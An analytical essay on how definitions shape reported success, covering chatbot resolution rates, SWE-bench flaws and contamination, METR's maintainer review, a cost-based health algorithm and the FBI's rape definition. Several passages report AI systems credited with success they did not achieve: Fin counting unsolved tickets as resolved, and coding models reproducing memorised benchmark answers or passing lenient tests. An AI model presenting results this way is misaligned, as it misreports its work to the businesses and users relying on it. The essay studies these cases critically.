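Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, but since 18 May 2026 it has used a looser definition for the resolution rate that businesses see on their dashboards. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives both formulas:

- old rate = verified resolutions ÷ all conversations
- new rate = (verified + contained resolutions) ÷ all conversations

In the example, the rate would immediately rise from 55% to 70%. The additional 150 conversations are the ones that Zendesk's own model had not confirmed as satisfactory. Zendesk also applied the new categories to conversations from the previous two years. This keeps the trend consistent, but a manager who had reported 55% for a month in 2025 might now see 70% on the dashboard for that month.

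Zendesk said its old categories predated AI agents that could carry out whole tasks and no longer captured the agents' "true value". It warned businesses that their rates might rise, and it shows the two kinds of resolution separately. The combined figure is useful to a manager planning next month's staffing, who needs to know how many conversations never reached a person. But "contained" would be a more accurate name for it than "resolved". Zendesk's guide *Automated resolution rate* advises businesses to exclude abandoned chats and "contained" interactions in which the user gives up.

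### What happened to the silent customers

Chatbot sellers have a reasonable case for counting some tickets as resolved when the customer stops replying. Many people don't say when a chatbot has helped them, so a seller that charged only for confirmed cases would go unpaid for much of its successful work.

Businesses also have an incentive to make successes look like failures. At an event in May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer charge for a conversation if the business's own staff replied after Fin. It soon withdrew the announcement, saying it had described its billing incorrectly. One user on its forum suggested that Intercom was worried businesses would have staff reply just to avoid the charge.

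The customer who started that discussion had a different complaint. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reported checking 40 tickets from the previous four weeks. Fin had marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved, but bosbeest found that it hadn't solved 9 of those. That leaves 7 of the 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake). This tiny sample from one dissatisfied business is weak evidence of Fin's average, but it shows that the error can be large for a particular business. An earlier version of the rules made such errors likely. Sher explained in *Fin AI Agent resolutions* that Intercom still counted a resolution by Fin if a customer asked a follow-up question and a member of staff answered before Fin could.

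Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, made a similar complaint a year later but gave no figures.

A better test would be how often customers contact the business again, through any channel, within a couple of weeks of their problem being marked resolved. Few businesses seem to know how often this happens. According to Gartner's *How to Measure and Interpret First Contact Resolution (FCR)* (2024), most service organisations believe they measure whether they solve problems at the first contact, but they usually look at only one channel. In August 2026, evidueMaker asked other Fin users, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, and an experienced user replied that they had never measured it and hoped such cases were rare.

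Since June 2026, Intercom's Fin has emailed customers who stop replying, after 24 hours by default, to confirm the outcome "rather than assuming it", according to *Follow-Up for Email* (2026). This makes silence somewhat more informative, but a customer who also ignores the email is still an unverified case. Businesses can see their confirmed and assumed rates separately, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent reporting*, so they could phone a random hundred customers from the assumed cases and ask whether their problem was resolved.

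Fin's advertised average resolution rate combines confirmed and assumed resolutions. Intercom put it at 67% in March 2026. In September, Salesforce (2026), which had just bought the company, put it at 76%. Fin may well have improved that much in six months, but the average would also rise if more customers gave up without complaining.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

If an AI agent solves customers' problems, fewer customers should need to speak to staff. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reported that a spokesman said technology, including AI, was making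 it easier and faster for customers to get help.

The bank's staff disputed this. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members say calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. They told the union the bank's claim was an "outright lie". The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes.

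On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

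In its statement, the bank conceded that it still needed the staff, but not that the figure of 2,000 was wrong. Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose staff used to take 50,000 calls a week, then demand rose to 55,000 and the bot handled 2,000 of them. Staff would now take 53,000 calls, which is 2,000 fewer than without the bot but 3,000 more than before. Weekly figures for all incoming calls, calls the bot completed and repeat calls would show whether this happened. Even if the bot did reduce calls to staff, that was not enough to justify cutting jobs if the total was rising.

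Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) argues, using banking as an example, that bots have generally not relieved human staff as promised. The consultancy attributes this to customers' reluctance to accept a machine's answer on complex matters, not to the bots' abilities. If so, a bot could give the right answer and be credited with a resolution even though the customer then phones the bank.

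### Issues that count as resolved when tests pass

AI agents that write software get a more objective test. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem begins with an "issue", which is a bug report or feature request. The project's developers have already resolved the issue and written tests for their solution.

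The AI model receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark counts the issue as resolved if the patched code passes the tests that the old code failed and still passes the tests that the old code passed.

This rule leaves no unverified cases, and it doesn't depend on anyone's patience with a chatbot. But developers wrote the tests to check their own solution, so a different solution that works can fail them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A model could fix the bug and still fail because it gave the function another name.

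In August 2024 OpenAI published a revised version of SWE-bench, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It removed problems whose tests were too specific, whose descriptions were too vague, or whose results depended on how the computer was set up.

Scores rose, as they should when a benchmark drops problems on which a correct answer can be marked wrong. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems, and 40 of the others are impossible, removing those 40 raises its score from 30% to 50%. OpenAI sells models that benefit from higher scores, but so do its competitors, and every model was tested on the same 500 problems. The reviewers also rejected problems for reasons that didn't depend on which model had failed them. The change was therefore defensible, although the new scores were not comparable with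 the old ones.

### OpenAI's second thoughts

By February 2026 OpenAI had concluded that SWE-bench Verified, its revision of SWE-bench, was no longer good enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one.

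The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

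The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a model had trouble solving. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those were impossible and all the rest were sound, an honest model could score at most 84%, and the best models were already close to that limit.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one included a setting that the tests required but the description didn't, along with the software version that had introduced it. Flawed tests had lowered the scores and memorised answers had raised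 them, so it was no longer clear what a high score measured.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The company may have had a competitive reason, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But it published examples that others could check, including embarrassing ones from its own model. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

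OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the problems broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

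If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken problems had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, and the supervised agents did so in 4.1%. Removing the broken problems could therefore lower some scores and raise others.

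### Would the maintainers accept it?

Even a good test checks only whether code works. The maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to merge into the software, also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed the tests, and published the results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

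METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review patches without knowing which came from AI. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much such decisions vary.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR reported 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Those two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

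| What counts as resolved | Approximate average rate |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58% |
| Patch passes the tests and a maintainer accepts it, adjusted | 33% |
| Patch passes the tests and a maintainer accepts it, unadjusted | 23% |

METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed, even after the adjustment. Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

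There is good evidence of a gap, since it appeared in all three projects, but its size is uncertain. It ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one maintainer made all the decisions. The 68% is also rough because it is based on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

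METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good fix. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, suggests that tests reject good fixes more often on the problems that are hardest for models. If so, METR underestimated the models' performance.

METR acknowledges that the comparison with human developers is also unfair to the models. A person can revise a patch after a critical review, but each model had a single attempt and no feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

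The choice of standard greatly affects estimates of what AI can do. METR often describes a model by its "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the horizon was about 50 minutes if a patch only had to pass the tests and 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept it. METR considers this difference robust, though the exact figures require some extrapolation. It found only weak evidence that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. That evidence largely disappeared when METR excluded GPT-5, the only model that didn't have the top score when it was released.

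Maintainers' approval isn't the right standard for every user. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better*, a LessWrong post about METR's data, called "mergeable" a vague term. The commenter had accepted every AI patch in a one-person project and fixed problems as they arose, and reported that the code was worse but the work went faster. Passing tests may be a better standard for that programmer, but a project that thousands of other programs depend on needs the stricter standard of maintainers' approval.

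Newer benchmarks include maintainers' judgment in the score. In June 2026 Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, released FrontierCode. Experienced maintainers wrote its criteria. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest problems, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Hyrax claims in its headline that 86.6% of AI pull requests fail, which is misleading because the figure covers only the hardest problems. The figure will probably also be outdated soon, given how fast scores rose on SWE-Bench Pro.

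## Telling an honest change of definition from a self-serving one

OpenAI's first revision of SWE-bench raised scores but was defensible, so a better score after a change of definition doesn't by itself show that the change was self-serving. Judging the change requires examining the target, the outcome a system is supposed to predict or bring about. Computer scientists mostly took the target as given and tested how well a model predicted it, until researchers in law and the social sciences began to ask where targets come from.

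### The target as a choice

Barocas and Selbst's law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, final version 2016) argues that an algorithm is only as good as its data and can inherit the prejudices of past decision makers. It also draws attention to an earlier step, the choice of a "target variable". *Fairness in Machine Learning* (lecture slides, 2016) describes this step as translating a problem into a question about the value of some variable, and notes that the right variable is often not obvious. For example, an employer that wants software to find good job applicants must decide whether a good employee is one who sells a lot or one who stays for years. A model could predict either accurately, but could recommend different people depending on which the employer chose.

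In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) treated the need to choose a target as an opportunity. Writing the target down can expose the beliefs and goals behind a project, which gives other people something specific to dispute.

### Cost in place of illness

The best-known test of a target concerns software that American health systems use to select patients for extra nursing and appointments. The software is supposed to find the people with the greatest health needs, which it does by predicting how much each patient's care will cost.

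In October 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared one such algorithm's scores with what later happened to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. Whether it treated the two groups alike depended on the reference standard:

| Patients with similar risk scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
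| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, apparently because Black patients had more difficulty getting care or trusted the health system less.

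The hospital automatically considered patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation treats the number of chronic illnesses as the right measure of need, which is also flawed because someone who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But missed diagnoses would make the gap look too small, and blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same pattern.

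To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained new models in the same way on the same data and changed only what each one predicted. The top 3% of patients selected by the cost model were 14.1% Black, compared with 26.7% for the model that predicted chronic illness. The chronic illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

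Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black. Random selection from the same score bands would have produced 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%.

Predicting cost made some sense, because one aim of the programme was to save money and insurers keep good records of what they pay. There is no evidence that the manufacturer chose cost to hide anything. The Society of Actuaries had also measured the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. An outside evaluation like this cannot reveal a problem with the institution's target, because it uses the same target.

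### Does the measure capture the concept?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offered a general method for finding such mistakes. They borrowed the social sciences' distinction between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and its operationalization, the measurable thing used in its place. Need for care is a construct, and cost is one operationalization of it. Confusing the two hides the assumptions that connect them.

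Their tests fall into two groups. Reliability concerns whether a measure gives similar results in similar circumstances. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness, and teaching ability hardly ever changes that fast. Validity concerns whether the measure captures the right thing, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Several of them apply directly to the systems in the earlier cases:

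- Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to one.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. It can mislead if those measures share a flaw. COMPAS would probably agree with other models that also use arrests.
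- Discriminant validity is weak when a measure picks up something else, as health care costs picked up access to doctors.
- Predictive validity is the ability to predict related facts that did not go into the measure. Cost failed here too, because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and must be supported by argument. An institution can't establish it with a single high correlation.

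*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) applies these ideas to generative AI. It separates three steps: defining a broad concept precisely, designing a scoring procedure, and applying that procedure to a particular dataset. Separating them helps to identify what an institution changed. OpenAI changed the dataset when it removed problems from SWE-bench, whereas Zendesk changed the definition when it began to include "contained" conversations in its resolution rate.

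*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's categories to examine language models that grade other models' output. It distinguishes random errors, which make grades inconsistent, from systematic errors, which make them biased. Having a model grade the same customer conversation ten times would reveal random errors, but it could miss systematic ones. A model that treats every unsupported claim that a refund has gone through as true could give the same wrong grade all ten times.

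### Orders, pressure or no neutral category

People who agree that a score is misleading may still disagree about the cause. Some suspect deliberate manipulation, and their best argument is that the errors regularly favour the institution. If ten independent decisions about counting were each equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour the institution about one time in 1,000. Sometimes there is also direct evidence, such as the 2019 email in which a Washington police captain asked officers to reclassify minor thefts.

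But pressure can produce the same pattern even when no one gives an order. Suppose 100 officers each handle 100 thefts a year, of which 40 are clearly serious, 40 are clearly minor and 20 are doubtful. If each officer records half of the doubtful thefts as serious, the city reports 5,000 serious thefts. If weekly questioning about the figures leads each officer to record eight doubtful thefts as serious instead of ten, the total falls 4%, to 4,800, though each officer has changed two decisions, neither of them plainly wrong.

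Campbell's law can operate this way without a conspiracy. This also weakens the argument from ten favourable decisions, because the decisions are not independent if the same pressure affected them all.

Other scholars question whether a correct definition ever existed. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that classification systems help produce the differences they describe. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, quotes their view that difference is "the prime negotiated entity in the construction of a classification system". On this view, no neutral category of "serious theft" existed before someone chose $50 as the cutoff, so moving the cutoff can't make the category less neutral.

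Suchman applies the point to Project Maven. The people who labelled images to train its software had 38 categories, and one was reportedly "ISIS pickup truck". A picture can show a truck, but usually not whom its driver works for. The label therefore contained a judgment that the image alone could not support, and software trained on it would learn to repeat it.

### Telling orders from pressure

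The most useful evidence would be which cases were recorded wrongly. Pressure should mainly affect doubtful cases, while someone falsifying a total can alter clear ones too. Independent reviewers could sort a sample of cases into clear and doubtful before learning how the institution had recorded them. If almost all the errors were in the doubtful group, pressure would be the likelier cause. Intent would be likelier if officers had also misrecorded clear cases, for example by valuing new $400 televisions at $49.

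Computer logs can show whether one person changed the category on many colleagues' reports, but they don't record spoken orders. People under severe pressure may also misrecord even clear cases on their own initiative. The score should reverse when the incentive disappears whether people were following orders or acting on their own, so a reversal doesn't show which happened.

The journalist Azmat Khan analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reports that air strikes had killed civilians in Iraq and Syria. Khan described a system that "seemed to function almost by design" to hide the true toll, according to Suchman. The assessments showed that the military repeatedly failed to detect civilians and to investigate on the ground. Those failures are consistent with either a policy of concealment or an organisation in which nobody had an incentive to look for civilian deaths.

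The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Dismissing a commander who falsified records may stop the falsification, but if pressure was the cause, the next commander will face the same weekly questions. The cause matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the score is right. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study finding that people overstate their height on dating websites. The average reported height will be too high whether those people are lying or mistaken.

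### Criticism without a neutral category

If institutions create every category, it is harder to object that a new definition departs from the true one. Critics can still object when a definition fails to serve the institution's stated purpose, as cost did when it was used to find the sickest patients. They can also object when an institution applies a threshold to its misses but not to its hits, or changes the rule without telling anyone.

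Jacobs and Wallach take a similar position on fairness, which they call "essentially contested" because people have several conflicting ideas of what it means. They ask whoever measures it to state which meaning they used and to argue about values openly instead of hiding the argument in the mathematics. They don't require everyone to agree on one meaning first.

Bowker and Star's own work shows that their view permits criticism. They studied racial classification under apartheid, and showing how officials made and applied the categories was part of the case against it. A critic of a police force or an army can do the same without claiming to know the one true definition of a robbery or a combatant.

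### A definition that raised the count

For more than 80 years, the FBI's national crime count defined rape as "the carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". In December 2011 the FBI director approved a broader definition, which took effect in 2013. The new definition covers penetration of the vagina or anus with any body part or object, and oral penetration by a sex organ, without the victim's consent. It includes male victims and does not require force.

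The change was bound to raise the count and make the agencies that adopted it look worse. According to the FBI's *Rape addendum*, which accompanied the 2013 figures, the recommendation came from an advisory board of law enforcement representatives. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the change was not self-serving. A police force can benefit from a high count if it brings more officers, as it did in Washington in 1958, and a high starting point makes later reductions easier to report. Five practical tests provide firmer evidence.

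### Scoring the same cases twice

If analysts score both old and new data under both definitions, they can separate a change in the world from a change in the rule. Some police agencies already sent the FBI details of each incident through a system called NIBRS, so the FBI could count the same 2013 offences in two ways:

| Offences recorded in NIBRS, 2013 | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
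| Rape of female victims | 26,994 | 26,994 |
| Rape of male victims | not counted | 611 |
| Sodomy | not counted | 7,602 |
| Sexual assault with an object | not counted | 3,043 |
| Total | 26,994 | 38,250 |

The FBI's new definition of rape raised the count by 41.7% without any additional crimes. Nationally, the FBI estimated 85,141 rapes in 2012 under the old definition and more than 113,000 in 2013 under the new one, according to Vice. Comparing those two numbers would show a rise of about a third, but under the old definition, rapes fell by 6.3% in 2013, Police Magazine reported. The FBI used only the old definition in its trend tables and warned readers not to mistake the broader count for an increase in violence.

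Scoring the same records twice doesn't reveal errors in them, and it can miss part of a new rule's effect. The FBI's comparison counts all 26,994 rapes of women under both the old and new definitions, which assumes that dropping the word "forcibly" added none. If police had been leaving out rapes without physical force under the old definition, the full effect was larger than 41.7%. NIBRS also covered only 6,328 of the 18,415 agencies that reported to the FBI, and those 6,328 were not a representative sample.

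Each agency reported under one definition, and the FBI used the proportions in NIBRS to estimate the other total, as the GSA's data page *Estimated number of rapes in US* explains, so most of the national comparison did not involve scoring cases twice. About 10,000 agencies were using the new definition, according to Murtha (2014). If officers at some of them were still recording rape in the old way, the conversion would have reduced counts that the new definition had never raised, and the 6.3% fall would be too large. Because of this conversion, the increases that Axios (2018) reported under both definitions do not count as two independent confirmations that rapes had increased.

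The FBI said it couldn't show trends under the new definition because it had only one year of figures. But NIBRS had collected the broader set of offences since the 1990s, according to the FBI's *Sex Offenses Reported via NIBRS in 2013*, so the FBI could have shown a longer trend, at least for agencies that had used the system throughout.

The Justice Department later used a better method when it redesigned its National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. During 2024, interviewers used the old questionnaire with about half of the households and the new one with the rest (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *NCVS Redesign 2025 Supporting Statement A*, 2024). The old questionnaire produced an estimate of 560,890 rapes and sexual assaults (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, 2025). The new one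 produced an estimate of 910,530, or 62% more (Truman and Tapp, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, 2026).

Because both halves of the survey covered the same year, a change in crime can't explain the gap. Chance could explain some of it, since the margin of error on the new estimate runs from about 640,000 to 1.18 million. Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the gap between the questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report, which is what you would expect from a better survey.

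### Judges who cannot see the answer

Reviewers can decide a sample of cases without seeing what the system concluded, just as the maintainers in METR's study judged patches without knowing which came from AI. This catches incorporation bias and the habit of reading doubtful evidence in the institution's favour. It misses evidence that was never recorded in the case file. It also doesn't correct a bad definition, because reviewers told to count police officers as militants will do so whether or not they see the system's output.

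A blind review could show whether officers were applying the FBI's new definition correctly. Reviewers would classify a sample of sexual assault reports themselves, without seeing the recorded offence. The addendum doesn't describe such a review. Murtha interpreted the higher count as rapes that police had previously recorded as lesser crimes and were now recording properly. The NIBRS table supports this for whole categories of offence, but it can't show whether officers judged consent correctly in individual cases.

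### Ranges and outside series

An institution can publish two scores, one using the harshest rule for unverified cases and one using the most generous. The range between them may be too wide to be useful, as with New York's 13% to 95% for ShotSpotter, and it doesn't account for errors in the verified cases.

The FBI published a single converted total for each definition, although it expected the change to affect states and agencies differently. It could have repeated the conversion with the highest and lowest ratios it found and published both results. Readers would then have known whether the 6.3% fall depended on which ratio the FBI used.

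An outside data series can reveal falsified or missing records that the institution's own files may not, even if its definition isn't identical. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the FBI's homicide rate fell by 15% in 2024 and the rate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, fell by 13.5%, although the health agency also counts negligent killings. As with Washington's two homicide counts, the totals can differ without either being wrong.

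For rape, the outside evidence is less precise. Police recorded 7.6% fewer rapes in 2025, according to Stateline's *Preliminary FBI data shows a sharp drop in violent crime*. The victim survey estimated a 12% fall in rapes and sexual assaults, which was not statistically significant. Only 53% of eligible households took part, and the survey lost two months of interviews to a government shutdown. The survey is therefore consistent with the police figures but can't confirm them. Because it was redesigned, anyone using it to check a police trend that runs from before 2024 to 2025 would also have to adjust for the new questionnaire.

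### Fixing the definition first

An institution that commits to a definition before it has any results can't pick the one that produces the best score. The FBI did this with its revised definition of rape. According to its *Reporting Rape in 2013* (2014), it approved the wording in December 2011 and issued the first manual on 17 January 2013. The year's figures had barely begun to arrive by then. FBI officials also expected the new definition to raise the count.

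Committing to a definition early doesn't make it valid. Developers can decide years in advance to predict patients' costs and still miss the sickest patients. An institution may also know from past data which definition will make it look good. And if it measures several things, it can wait for the results before choosing which to report.

In October 2026 the Justice Department said that violent victimization had fallen by 25% in 2025, the largest fall since 1973, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026). That figure leaves out simple assault, which made up 71% of the violent incidents in the survey. With simple assault included, the rate fell by about 10%, from 28.7 to 25.7 per 1,000 people, which was not a statistically significant change. Leaving out simple assault is a reasonable way to track serious violence, but a headline about "violent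 crime" should mention the exclusion.

The FBI set the wording of the new definition of rape in advance, but not the date when each police agency would adopt it. Some agencies kept reporting under the old definition, and one of the 2013 tables, for metropolitan areas, combined counts made under both. An agency that delayed the switch could therefore make its area look safer than a neighbouring one. The FBI attributed the delays to agencies' record-keeping systems. That is plausible, but readers can't tell from the published figures whether an agency was waiting for new software or putting off reporting more rapes.
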